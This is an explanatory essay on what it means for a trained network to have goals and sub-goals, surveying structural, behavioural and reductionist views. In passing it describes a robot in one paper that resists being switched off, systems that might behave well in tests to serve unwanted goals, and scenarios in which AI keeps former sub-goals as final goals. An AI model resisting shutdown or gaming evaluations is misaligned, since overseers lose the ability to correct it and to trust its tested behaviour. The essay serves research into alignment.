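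In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith discusses an argument that a model already optimizing explicitly for reward has the best possible contents in its goal slot, so further training would improve only the engine and leave the goal unchanged. He notes that the argument makes most sense if the slot and the engine are quite separable.

A system can meet the 2019 definition without having a goal slot. For example, the taxi's search might consider only streets that have led to schools. The taxi would still have an internal objective and compare plans by it, but if someone changed the objective to "reach the harbour", the search would never consider the harbour road. So evidence that a system lacks a replaceable goal is not necessarily evidence that it lacks an internal objective.

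Researchers have tried to find such a slot and change what is in it. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* loosely defines an agent's goal as whatever determines what its search is currently directed towards. This suggests editing that part to see whether the agent competently pursues something else. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a researcher tried this on a small agent in a simple open-ended world. The edits could partly redirect reflexes tied to particular goals, but the researcher could not find a general ability to reason towards a goal. *Searching for Goals*, another write-up of the same work, concludes that the agent had no long-range reasoning that could be redirected. By the 2019 criteria, a small agent in a simple world is unlikely to learn search, so the result is weak evidence about large models. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had more success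 in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, where they located stored plans in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### What counts as search, and as an objective

The definition gives clear answers for a bottle cap and for a chess program that examines thousands of moves, but other cases are harder. An image classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Labels are outputs, and the definition allows a search through outputs, so a classifier seems to qualify as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are generally not optimizers. They could reply that a classifier's scores are how it arrives at an answer, and don't measure how well an outcome meets some further standard. But the definition doesn't state that requirement, and they concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

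A strict reading has the opposite problem, because it can exclude a planner that solves one sub-problem after another and may never compare two complete plans. *What's General-Purpose Search* describes how a person might plan a shopping trip this way. Time is the tightest constraint, so the person first finds a gap in the calendar, then picks whichever shop will be closest, and leaves details such as getting frozen food home quickly for later. The General Problem Solver worked in much the same way, so a definition of search that excludes this kind of planning also excludes the classic example of a program with sub-goals. If such planning does count as search, researchers should look inside networks for constraints and sub-problems as well as for lists of scored options.

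A network can represent an objective even if no single weight stands for it. Suppose that the flight-booking assistant has learned Alice's real values for price and stops, −1 and −5, but stores only their sum, −6, and their difference, 4. Neither number is the value of a stop, but anyone can recover that value by subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result. Setting both stored numbers to −1 would make the assistant indifferent to stops. An objective spread across many weights can therefore still be represented, provided that some rule recovers it and that changing it changes the network's choices. The same rule must work across different kinds of situation, because if researchers needed a new one for each kind, "objective" would just be a name for a collection of habits.

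Even an objective that researchers have located precisely has no unique numerical form. Abel and Ho point out, in discussing utility theory, that very different numbers can express the same preferences. For example, doubling all of a system's scores and adding ten doesn't change its choices, so researchers should look for the ranking the numbers produce.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find goals this way, because different systems, or different algorithms within one system, may pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into classes, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal objectives. The networks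 only sorted points, so they were not optimizers in the 2019 sense, and it is hard to identify a task from raw weights because many different weight settings compute the same thing.

Their other objection, that what a goal is about depends partly on the outside world, is more troublesome. A mouse may search for something yellow without knowing anything about cheese, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus. Someone who holds the structural view can say that the mouse's goal is yellow things, just as the taxi's may be yellow gates. But the objection also applies to an internal symbol such as "X17", because researchers who find it can't tell what it refers to until they see how it connects with the world.

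Finally, a system can act purposefully without meeting the definition. A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a table of the best move for every position blocks threats and never loses, but it does no search. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, it would keep making the old moves, while a program that searches could play the new game well as soon as someone reversed its objective. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice encoded their progress through a task and did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them.

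### Current versions of the view

The 2019 account is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches it and applies it to any flexible model trained in small steps, including one that only predicts the next word. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the argument that compression and complex tasks make learned search likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more cautious version in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025). He defines a system's internally represented goals as the criteria it uses to evaluate possible plans, insofar as it explicitly evaluates them. He distinguishes these from the goals that best describe its behaviour. For example, a company may justify every major decision by its humanitarian mission, yet behave as if it first ruled out plans that plainly conflicted with the mission and then chose the most profitable one left. Kokotajlo also places a language model's slower, more deliberate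 thinking in its written reasoning. If the model lists three plans there and compares them, the search is partly in the text, but that text counts only if the model's behaviour depends on it, as with an agent's to-do list.

Goals of this kind may depend on context. Kokotajlo imagines a company that pursues profit but would switch to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. It is not balancing two goals, because then it would also give some money to relief elsewhere. A sub-goal can also persist without the goal it originally served. A model may at first gather resources because it works out that they will help it to be useful. That reasoning takes computation, so training gradually removes it, and the model goes on gathering resources without it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's forecast accompanies, AI systems end up with former sub-goals of this sort as final goals.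 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had given that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Abel and Ho's reason for caring about representations doesn't depend on search. A rat can learn one path that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two paths, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a path. A system that stores only behaviour has no representations of the goals to combine.

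Other researchers now use internal structure and behaviour together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's actions against both the facts and the agent's internal representation of them. Suppose a school has moved and the taxi drives to the old building. From outside, this looks like a failure to pursue the goal. But if the network still represents the school at its old address, the trip is evidence that the taxi was trying to reach the school.

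## The view that a goal is defined by how behaviour responds to change

People attribute goals to each other every day without looking inside anyone's head. Some researchers hold that a system has a goal if its behaviour changes in the right way when circumstances change, whatever goes on inside it. To test whether the taxi was heading for yellow gates, the owner could repaint the gate at the fire station and see where the taxi stops next time.

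The view owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. A person can often predict a chess program's next move this way without having seen its code. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour.

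Interpretationism is a closely related position in philosophy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They raise it because language models sometimes seem to refer to new things, which is hard to explain if the models only pass on human text, as a photocopier does. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires and does not require consciousness or intelligence.

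Animal psychologists use an experiment called reward devaluation to distinguish goals from habits. They make an outcome worthless to an animal and see whether the animal stops working for it. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that has learned to find water at one place in a maze. The experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists following Anthony Dickinson's 1985 work take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If the rat keeps returning many times before it stops, a slowly fading habit would explain its behaviour just as well.

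Sub-goals can be tested the same way. If the child is already at school, phoning the repair shop no longer helps get them there, so a parent who was phoning for that reason will stop. The agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open failed this kind of test.

### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea by defining an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

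Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter can now change the set-up, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

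| Set-up | Chance of cheese after a step right | Chance of cheese after a step left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mouse that pursues cheese will switch to the left in the second and third set-ups. The switch in the third shows that the mouse adapts to how its steps affect its position. In the fourth, its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it has no reason to respond if the ice becomes more or less slippery. Its position therefore mattered only as a means to getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues cut causal links in this way to separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values for its consequences. They prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies a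 system's decisions and final goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose the best policy available.

By this definition, most networks trained by reinforcement learning are not agents. If someone reverses the taxi's steering after training, a network that has learned fixed responses will turn the wrong way at every junction. But if the steering had been reversed from the start, training would have produced a different network. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will respond to temperature as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

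This seems right for simple systems, whose apparent goals largely belong to whatever made them, but it is less convincing for a network that can learn within a single trip. If a taxi's network detected that left turns were taking the car right and began to compensate, it would adapt without any change to its weights. The definition would then apply to the trained network itself.

The results also depend on what the experimenter includes in the model. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its final goal. Many training methods combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts reward. In one version, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, an actor that pursues a high score from the critic and a critic that pursues accurate predictions. A coarser model of the same system has one agent, which pursues reward.

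### Intended means and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, used the same approach to define what an agent intends, and their definition covers sub-goals. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become at least as good for the agent once that action was also certain to cause the outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would be just as happy not to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Then she intends to make them grow by watering them.

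The definition excludes side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. So under this definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Rao and Georgeff's logic also treated the pain of having a tooth filled as an unintended side effect, but it took intentions as given, whereas Ward and colleagues derive them from what would change the agent's choice.

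The formal condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U with Y fixed as under π, in settings W].

E stands for expected value and U for the agent's total utility, which measures how good the result is for the agent. Y is a set of outcomes. A setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out, and W specifies the settings in which each outcome is fixed. The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if the outcomes in Y still came out as they would have under π. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds for some alternative and would fail if anything were removed from Y or W.

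One of the paper's examples is a robot that fetches coffee. We can add numbers to this example. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the robot and fetching beans subtracts 0.1, so fetching beans and making coffee yields 0.9. If it runs the empty machine without fetching beans, it gets 0. The robot also makes a noise on its way to the beans.

| Outcome fixed in advance | Value of fetching beans | Value of skipping them | Did the robot intend the outcome? |
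|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | |
| Beans in the machine | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Coffee made | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Noise in the corridor | 0.9 | 0 | No |

Fixing the beans raises the alternative's value from 0 to 1, which is more than 0.9, so having beans was part of the robot's reason for its plan. Fixing only the noise leaves the value at 0. Fixing both also gives 1, but the noise adds nothing, so the requirement that nothing in Y be superfluous excludes the pair. In the paper's version, the robot also resists attempts to switch it off, and staying on counts as intended for the same reason as having beans.

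The definition has to consider sets of outcomes because an agent can act for several reasons that are too weak individually. In the paper, Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, giving yields 12 − 6 = 6. She would still give if she were sure of getting one benefit anyway, because keeping her money would yield only 4, but not if she were sure of two, because keeping it would then yield 8. Any two of the benefits therefore meet the condition, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she does not intend this because it is not part of any such pair.

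The definition is restricted to particular settings to exclude outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a video service recommends clips to keep a user watching, and on some evenings the user falls asleep with the app on. The service gets its viewing time on those evenings whatever it recommends, so under the definition it intends to keep the user watching only on evenings when its recommendations affect whether they do.

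What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. Louis plans to kill his uncle and, on the way to his house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision affects. They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent values, as the beans do and the noise does not.

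### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Applying the inequality requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, which nobody can read off a trained network, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. The experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. For example, if someone fills the machine with beans and the robot no longer goes to fetch them, the robot had intended to have beans. As before, the set of fixed outcomes must not include any unnecessary ones.

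The two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. First, it must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention (deliberate change to its environment). Second, it must choose its original policy over the alternative only if the original is strictly better.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing the beans as they would have been anyway leaves the value of the robot's original plan at 0.9. If an optimal robot now switches to another plan, that plan must be worth at least 0.9, which is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, if the other plan is now worth more than 0.9, an optimal robot must switch. The second condition covers ties. Without it, if fetching beans did not lower a plan's value, both plans would be worth 1 once the machine was full, and a robot that kept fetching beans out of indifference would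 appear not to have intended to have them.

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to the CoinRun agents, with the expected results, and to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 urged the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

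In a word game, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana. The researchers then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then hinted at the fruit. An agent with a sub-goal would behave this way, but so would a system working through a list of two words. It would be more informative to have the user say "banana" straight away and see whether the model still tried to get them to say "monkey".

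A translation task showed how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a dangerous text for a user, but refused when the user claimed to know its contents already. A simple application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user dangerous knowledge, because its behaviour changed once the user was said to have that knowledge. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence named the subject of the text, which the model had not identified before. Ward and colleagues also suggest that the model may have understood the text from the start, and that the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than establish that the user had the knowledge. The same difficulty affects any test that changes a language model's circumstances by changing its prompt.

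It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm, but it follows the same rule as before. A language model's weights do not change during a conversation either, so in one sense it too follows a single fixed rule for turning input text into output text. Counting any different output as a change of policy would give thermostats intentions, while requiring the rule itself to change would mean GPT-4 has none. Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as a description of the environment and the model as something that selects a policy for it. This is reasonable when the model can respond to news about what its actions will cause. A thermostat cannot respond to the news that its heater has been converted into a cooler. But this is still a choice about how to describe the system, which behaviour alone does not settle.

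### Imperfect agents and untested combinations

No trained network is robustly optimal. One that fails to adapt may lack the goal, but it may also have missed the change or failed to find a better plan. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for their method to be useful, since it adapts to many kinds of task. They also cite Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an agent must encode an approximate causal model of its environment to adapt nearly optimally. A system that passes enough behavioural tests would therefore need some internal structure too, although having a model of the world is not the same as having an objective.

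The requirement that nothing be superfluous is hard to check in practice, because 20 possible outcomes give more than a million combinations to fix, even before considering the settings. Ward and colleagues concede that checking them all is infeasible. Testing outcomes one at a time shows only whether each was a sufficient reason on its own. If an experimenter guaranteed Alice the tax deduction and nothing else, she would still donate, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she did not care about the deduction.

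In a newer experiment, a real system passed such a test most of the time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. In one layout, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

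So in most runs the model did not pursue the key when the key was useless, unlike the agent in the game of keys and chests. The researchers suggest that the exceptions came from an association between keys and progress that the model had learned from text about games. Neither a sub-goal nor a habit describes all the runs, and a definition that requires perfect adaptation does not allow for a mixture. The same paper mentions that a system with unwanted goals may behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals, which is a more serious limit of behavioural tests.

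### A measure of goal-directedness

If adaptation is usually partial, a measure may be more useful than a yes-or-no definition. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum is over the system's decisions. At each decision, s is what the system observes, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options. The candidate predictions m are policies that pursue U with different degrees of competence. For each level of success, m is the most random policy that achieves it, so the only assumptions made about the system are its goal and its skill.

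Suppose that a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its behaviour gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, this prediction's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness, the difference between the two scores, is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also have a goal-directedness of 0.69, because its behaviour would be just as predictable from the cheese's position.

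In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the measure fell towards zero as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally. When many policies reach the target, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

The measure does not always separate sub-goals from final goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. They write that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". The measure also covers only situations in which people have observed the system. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from things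 that merely coincided with them.

### The objection that any behaviour maximises something

An old objection to definitions based on behaviour is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the taxi's movements maximise a function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of movements and 0 to every other sequence. The same construction works for a brick lying still. So if a goal is just a utility function that behaviour maximises, we learn nothing about a system by attributing a goal to it.

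One reply is to consider only utility functions over things other than the policy's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows this. They grant that every policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and they conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. In the cliff world, highly random policies scored low for every utility function of this restricted kind that the researchers' search could find.

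Another reply is to prefer simple utility functions. The function built for the taxi is as long as a record of its movements, so it doesn't help predict them, whereas "reach a yellow gate" is short and helps predict much of what the taxi does. This fits Dennett's emphasis on useful prediction. Kenton and colleagues object to a definition of this kind, in which a system is an agent if an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. When a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, describing the choice directly is already about as short as a description can be, so an objective can hardly shorten it. The definition also depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

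Interventions provide a further reply. If the machine is already full of beans, the coffee robot should repeat the same movements if its goal is that exact sequence, but stop if its goal is coffee. An observer who states the supposed goal before the intervention can therefore be wrong. Interventions rule out utility functions fitted to one episode, but a critic could still write one that rewards the robot for whatever it does in each possible circumstance. This reply therefore still needs a limit on which utility functions are allowed.

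Such limits can have real consequences. For example, Abel and Ho recount a proof that Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent state, cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

A small example shows why. Suppose the taxi passes two junctions and takes the left or the right street at each. Its owner accepts trips with two turns in the same direction and rejects all others. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for the two streets after the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ those after the second. Left-left must have a higher total reward than left-right, so L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂, which means L₂ > R₂. Right-right must have a higher total reward than right-left, so R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂, which means R₂ > L₂. No values of L₂ and R₂ satisfy both inequalities. A reward that depended on the whole trip could express the owner's preference.

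So if goals had to be Markov rewards, some preferences would not be goals. Abel and Ho also report a later theorem, by Michael Bowling and others, that such a reward is enough exactly when the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how rewards combine over time. But these theorems do not answer the objection by themselves, because they concern preferences among policies and the objection is about behaviour. A taxi that always turns left at both junctions still maximises a simple Markov reward, with 1 for each left-hand street and 0 for the others.

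Even with sensible limits, several goals may fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone can distinguish a system that pursues one goal from one that pursues a more finely specified version of it, and they think researchers who look inside networks face the same problem. The problem arose in the cliff world when the target area was large. The agent always went to the nearest part of the area, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward the researchers had used. They could have blocked the nearest squares to see whether the agent went to the others. If it had, that would have ruled out "reach these squares", but its behaviour would still have fit both "reach any square in the area" and "reach the nearest open square".

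## The view that goal talk only summarises learned habits

If several goals fit a system's behaviour equally well, one response is to stop asking which of them it really has. Belrose and Pope (2024) take roughly this position in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They defend goal reductionism, on which "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior", against goal realism, on which a goal inside the system comes first and explains what the system does. On their view, training gives a network many heuristics that respond to particular contexts, and a goal may or may not be found that sums them up. Their main target is an argument, based on counting the goals a system could have, that AI systems will probably scheme against people.

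The taxi's network might contain one response to the name of a district, another to yellow gates and hundreds to particular junctions. If so, "It was looking for a yellow gate" summarises what these responses did together when the taxi stopped at the fire station, and doesn't name a further cause.

This view is close to the behavioural one, and Belrose and Pope count Dennett as an ally. But the reductionist also claims that the system contains heuristics and no goal that produces them. On this view, a goal that fits a system's behaviour in some situations is a weak guide to what it will do in others. The claim is milder than it may sound, since Belrose wrote in a later exchange that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

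### The cost of a replaceable goal

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) gives one argument for the view. The structural account describes a "goal slot" whose contents can change while the system's abilities stay the same, and such a slot would be inefficient to learn. In a fully separable system, a planner uses a world model to predict the result of each plan, and a reward function ranks the results. Designers can swap any of these three parts. But planning at every step takes a lot of computation, so most learned systems store the results of planning as habits or value estimates instead. A system that trains for only one reward can save even more computation, because it only needs to know what matters for that reward.

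Suppose a town has 1,000 addresses and 400 junctions, with up to four streets at each junction. A taxi that only drives to one school can store the right turn for each junction in 400 entries and never has to plan. A taxi whose destination can change could store a map of up to 1,600 entries and search it on every trip. For the school alone, the map is up to four times as large as the list of turns and slower to use. But storing turns for every address would take 400,000 entries, at least 250 times as many as the map.

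The argument is therefore much better for narrow systems than for general ones. Millidge describes a trade-off curve on which people and neural networks sit at various points, and leaves open how steep it is for very capable systems. But Belrose and Pope conclude that future systems will not have a separate slot for goals. They also say that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. Commenters on their essay pointed out that this doesn't show the network will have no modules, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they turned out very modular.

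Not everyone who worries about the goals of AI systems assumes that such systems have a slot that holds a goal. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Nate Soares says he never meant that any practical AI will be cleanly organised around a single objective.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that researchers would learn little from an internal objective even if they found one. In their example, a hospital uses a system to plan operations. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since it searches through options and scores them by an explicit objective. But its behavior depends on the proposals as well as the scores.

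Suppose 90% of the proposals are ordinary operations, which the classifier gives a 2% risk of a lawsuit, and 9.9% are unusually careful operations, which it gives a 1% risk. The remaining 0.1% are plans for the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. The classifier gives these a 0.1% risk, because past plans that mentioned a lot of cleaning seldom led to lawsuits. If the system picks the lowest-risk plan from N proposals, the chance that it picks an ordinary operation is 0.9^N, and the chance that it picks endless cleaning is 1 − 0.999^N.

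| Number of proposals | Ordinary operation | Careful operation | Cleaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The objective is the same in every row. With ten proposals the hospital gets good surgery, and with 10,000 it gets none, which would lead to many lawsuits. Belrose and Pope don't expect more search to produce cunning plans either. Blackmailing the managers into cancelling all surgery would prevent malpractice, but the classifier learned from ordinary plans, so adding another mention of checking or cleaning would lower the score more than blackmail would. They accept that a search inside a real network would be less crude than this one, but they think its own biases would only separate the system's behaviour further from the score.

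Someone who holds the structural view can accept all of this and say that the objective has the wrong label. The system does pursue low scores from the classifier, and gets better at it as N grows, but the assumption that a low score means few lawsuits is wrong. Working out what "X17" stands for in a planner presents the same difficulty. Still, the example shows that someone can find a component, name it and wrongly predict what the whole system will do.

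The example also depends on a score that is inaccurate for unusual plans. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, began with random moves and reached superhuman play through training with search. More search helped because the rules determine exactly who has won. A network whose internal score stayed accurate in unusual situations would behave more like AlphaZero than like the hospital planner, and nobody can tell from the definition alone which one a given network will resemble.

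### Fodor's frog

In a frog's pond, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches just as many flies as one that aims at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not favour one kind of frog over the other, and took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, say the mistake is to assume that the frog has a precise inner goal. If "aiming at flies" is only a rough description of how frogs behave, there is no further fact about whether a frog aims at flies or at black dots, so natural selection does not have to favour one over the other.

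People who hold this view are optimistic about training because they think it only has to produce a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, without also having to install the right inner goal. In their view, such a system is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

The problem is the phrase "likely to meet". The CoinRun agent behaved well until the researchers moved the coin. Commenters on the essay gave the example of human fertility, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Human drives led to plenty of children in the environment where they evolved, but lead to far fewer in a modern city.

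The reductionist may well be right that nothing determines what the frog "really" aims at. But there is still a fact about whether it will snap at a black pellet in a laboratory, even before anyone throws one. Giving up precise inner goals therefore removes a philosophical puzzle but doesn't solve the practical problem of goal misgeneralization.

### Reducing goals to mechanisms

The most important reply to Belrose and Pope is that reductionism about goals may be right, but goals could reduce to mechanisms inside the system rather than to its behaviour. Physicists, for instance, reduce temperature to the motion of molecules rather than to thermometer readings.

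Belrose and Pope anticipate this in a footnote. They argue that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than the goal. They say the argument isn't conclusive, and the General Problem Solver shows why. Changing its goal from "son at school" to "son at harbour" changes the plan, so goal and behaviour are linked as the argument requires, but the program produces the plan by reading the goal.

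People's goals seem to work as causes too. One commenter gave the example of buying a flight to New York in order to go there, where the traveller's idea of the trip partly explains the purchase. Others compared the essay's position to behaviourism, which tried to explain people without reference to their inner states and which psychologists largely abandoned. Someone in the same discussion defended the position by arguing that behaviourism suits AI better than people, because the update formulas directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. But the formulas do this by changing weights. As Turner emphasised in the argument about reward, an update strengthens the computation behind an action, and different computations can lead to the same action.

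One can also study behaviour first without being a reductionist. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that tools for finding beliefs and desires inside networks have problems even in standard cases. It recommends starting from how language models behave in their surroundings, an approach it calls anti-reductionist.

To be useful, goal reductionism must also help predict behaviour, as saying that a chess program "is trying to win" helps predict its moves. Belrose and Pope answer that their view makes goals easy to predict from training data. If people would describe the behaviour in the data as pursuing a goal, a system that models the data well will behave in ways that fit the same description. They leave open which patterns gain influence in unfamiliar situations, and how the patterns combine when a system acts over a long period.

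People most need the prediction in those cases. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, some models solved the problems and others chose option A, though all were trained with the same data and reward, so an account based only on the data could not have distinguished between them. Adding each model's earlier training and existing abilities to the account would help, but that is already a step towards explaining behaviour by what is inside the model.

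### Shard theory

Pope had earlier worked out a less strict position, shard theory, with Turner. It holds that a mind has several learned influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in some contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Repetition turns these into a "friendship" shard. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial networks, in which reinforcement makes a shard more likely to become active again when the network is in a similar state.

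Unlike a simple heuristic, a shard can have something like a goal. Turner and Pope describe shards as bidding for plans. A child's juice shard favours plans that the child's model of the world predicts will end in juice, even plans the child has never carried out. Suppose the juice shard bids 3 for going to the kitchen when a pouch of juice is in view and 1 when it isn't, while a friendship shard always bids 2 for going to the garden. The child goes to the kitchen if the juice is in view and to the garden otherwise. The child wants both juice and company, but which one the child wants more depends on whether the juice is in view.

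Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". The second is a familiar picture of people, and it would explain why a system might pursue a goal skilfully in one setting and ignore it in another. But in a discussion on *ricraz's Shortform*, a page kept by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, an advocate of the theory agreed that there was "a substantial gap" in its account of how shards negotiate and plan. Without that explanation, the theory can fit almost any mixture of behaviour after the fact. Turner and others have since looked for shards in a network that solves mazes, which is a better test than more examples from human life.

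### What a sub-goal would be

For a goal reductionist, a network has sub-goals only in the sense in which it has goals. An observer divides its behaviour into steps and describes one as serving another. The connection between the steps may come from the people whose behaviour the network learned to imitate. The hospital's language model might put antibiotics before an operation because doctors who wrote such plans wanted to prevent infection, not because of the classifier's score. If the patient no longer needs the operation, the model will probably leave out the antibiotics too, but only if it has learned from enough similar cases, because nothing else in the system would make it drop both steps together.

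In shard theory, a sub-goal can be more than a description of learned habits. A later essay, *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, uses Turner and Pope's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, to search for it and to model where it might be. If the juice shard favours searching because the baby's model of the world predicts that searching will lead to juice, then searching is a sub-goal much like one in a planner. In that case, the baby should stop searching after learning that there is no juice in the house.

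But the same reinforcement could also strengthen searching in its own right. The baby would then keep hunting for pouches in a house without juice, just as the agent in the game of keys and chests kept collecting keys. Both kinds of learning could happen in the same baby, and we couldn't tell how much of each there was by watching the baby on ordinary days, when there is juice to find.

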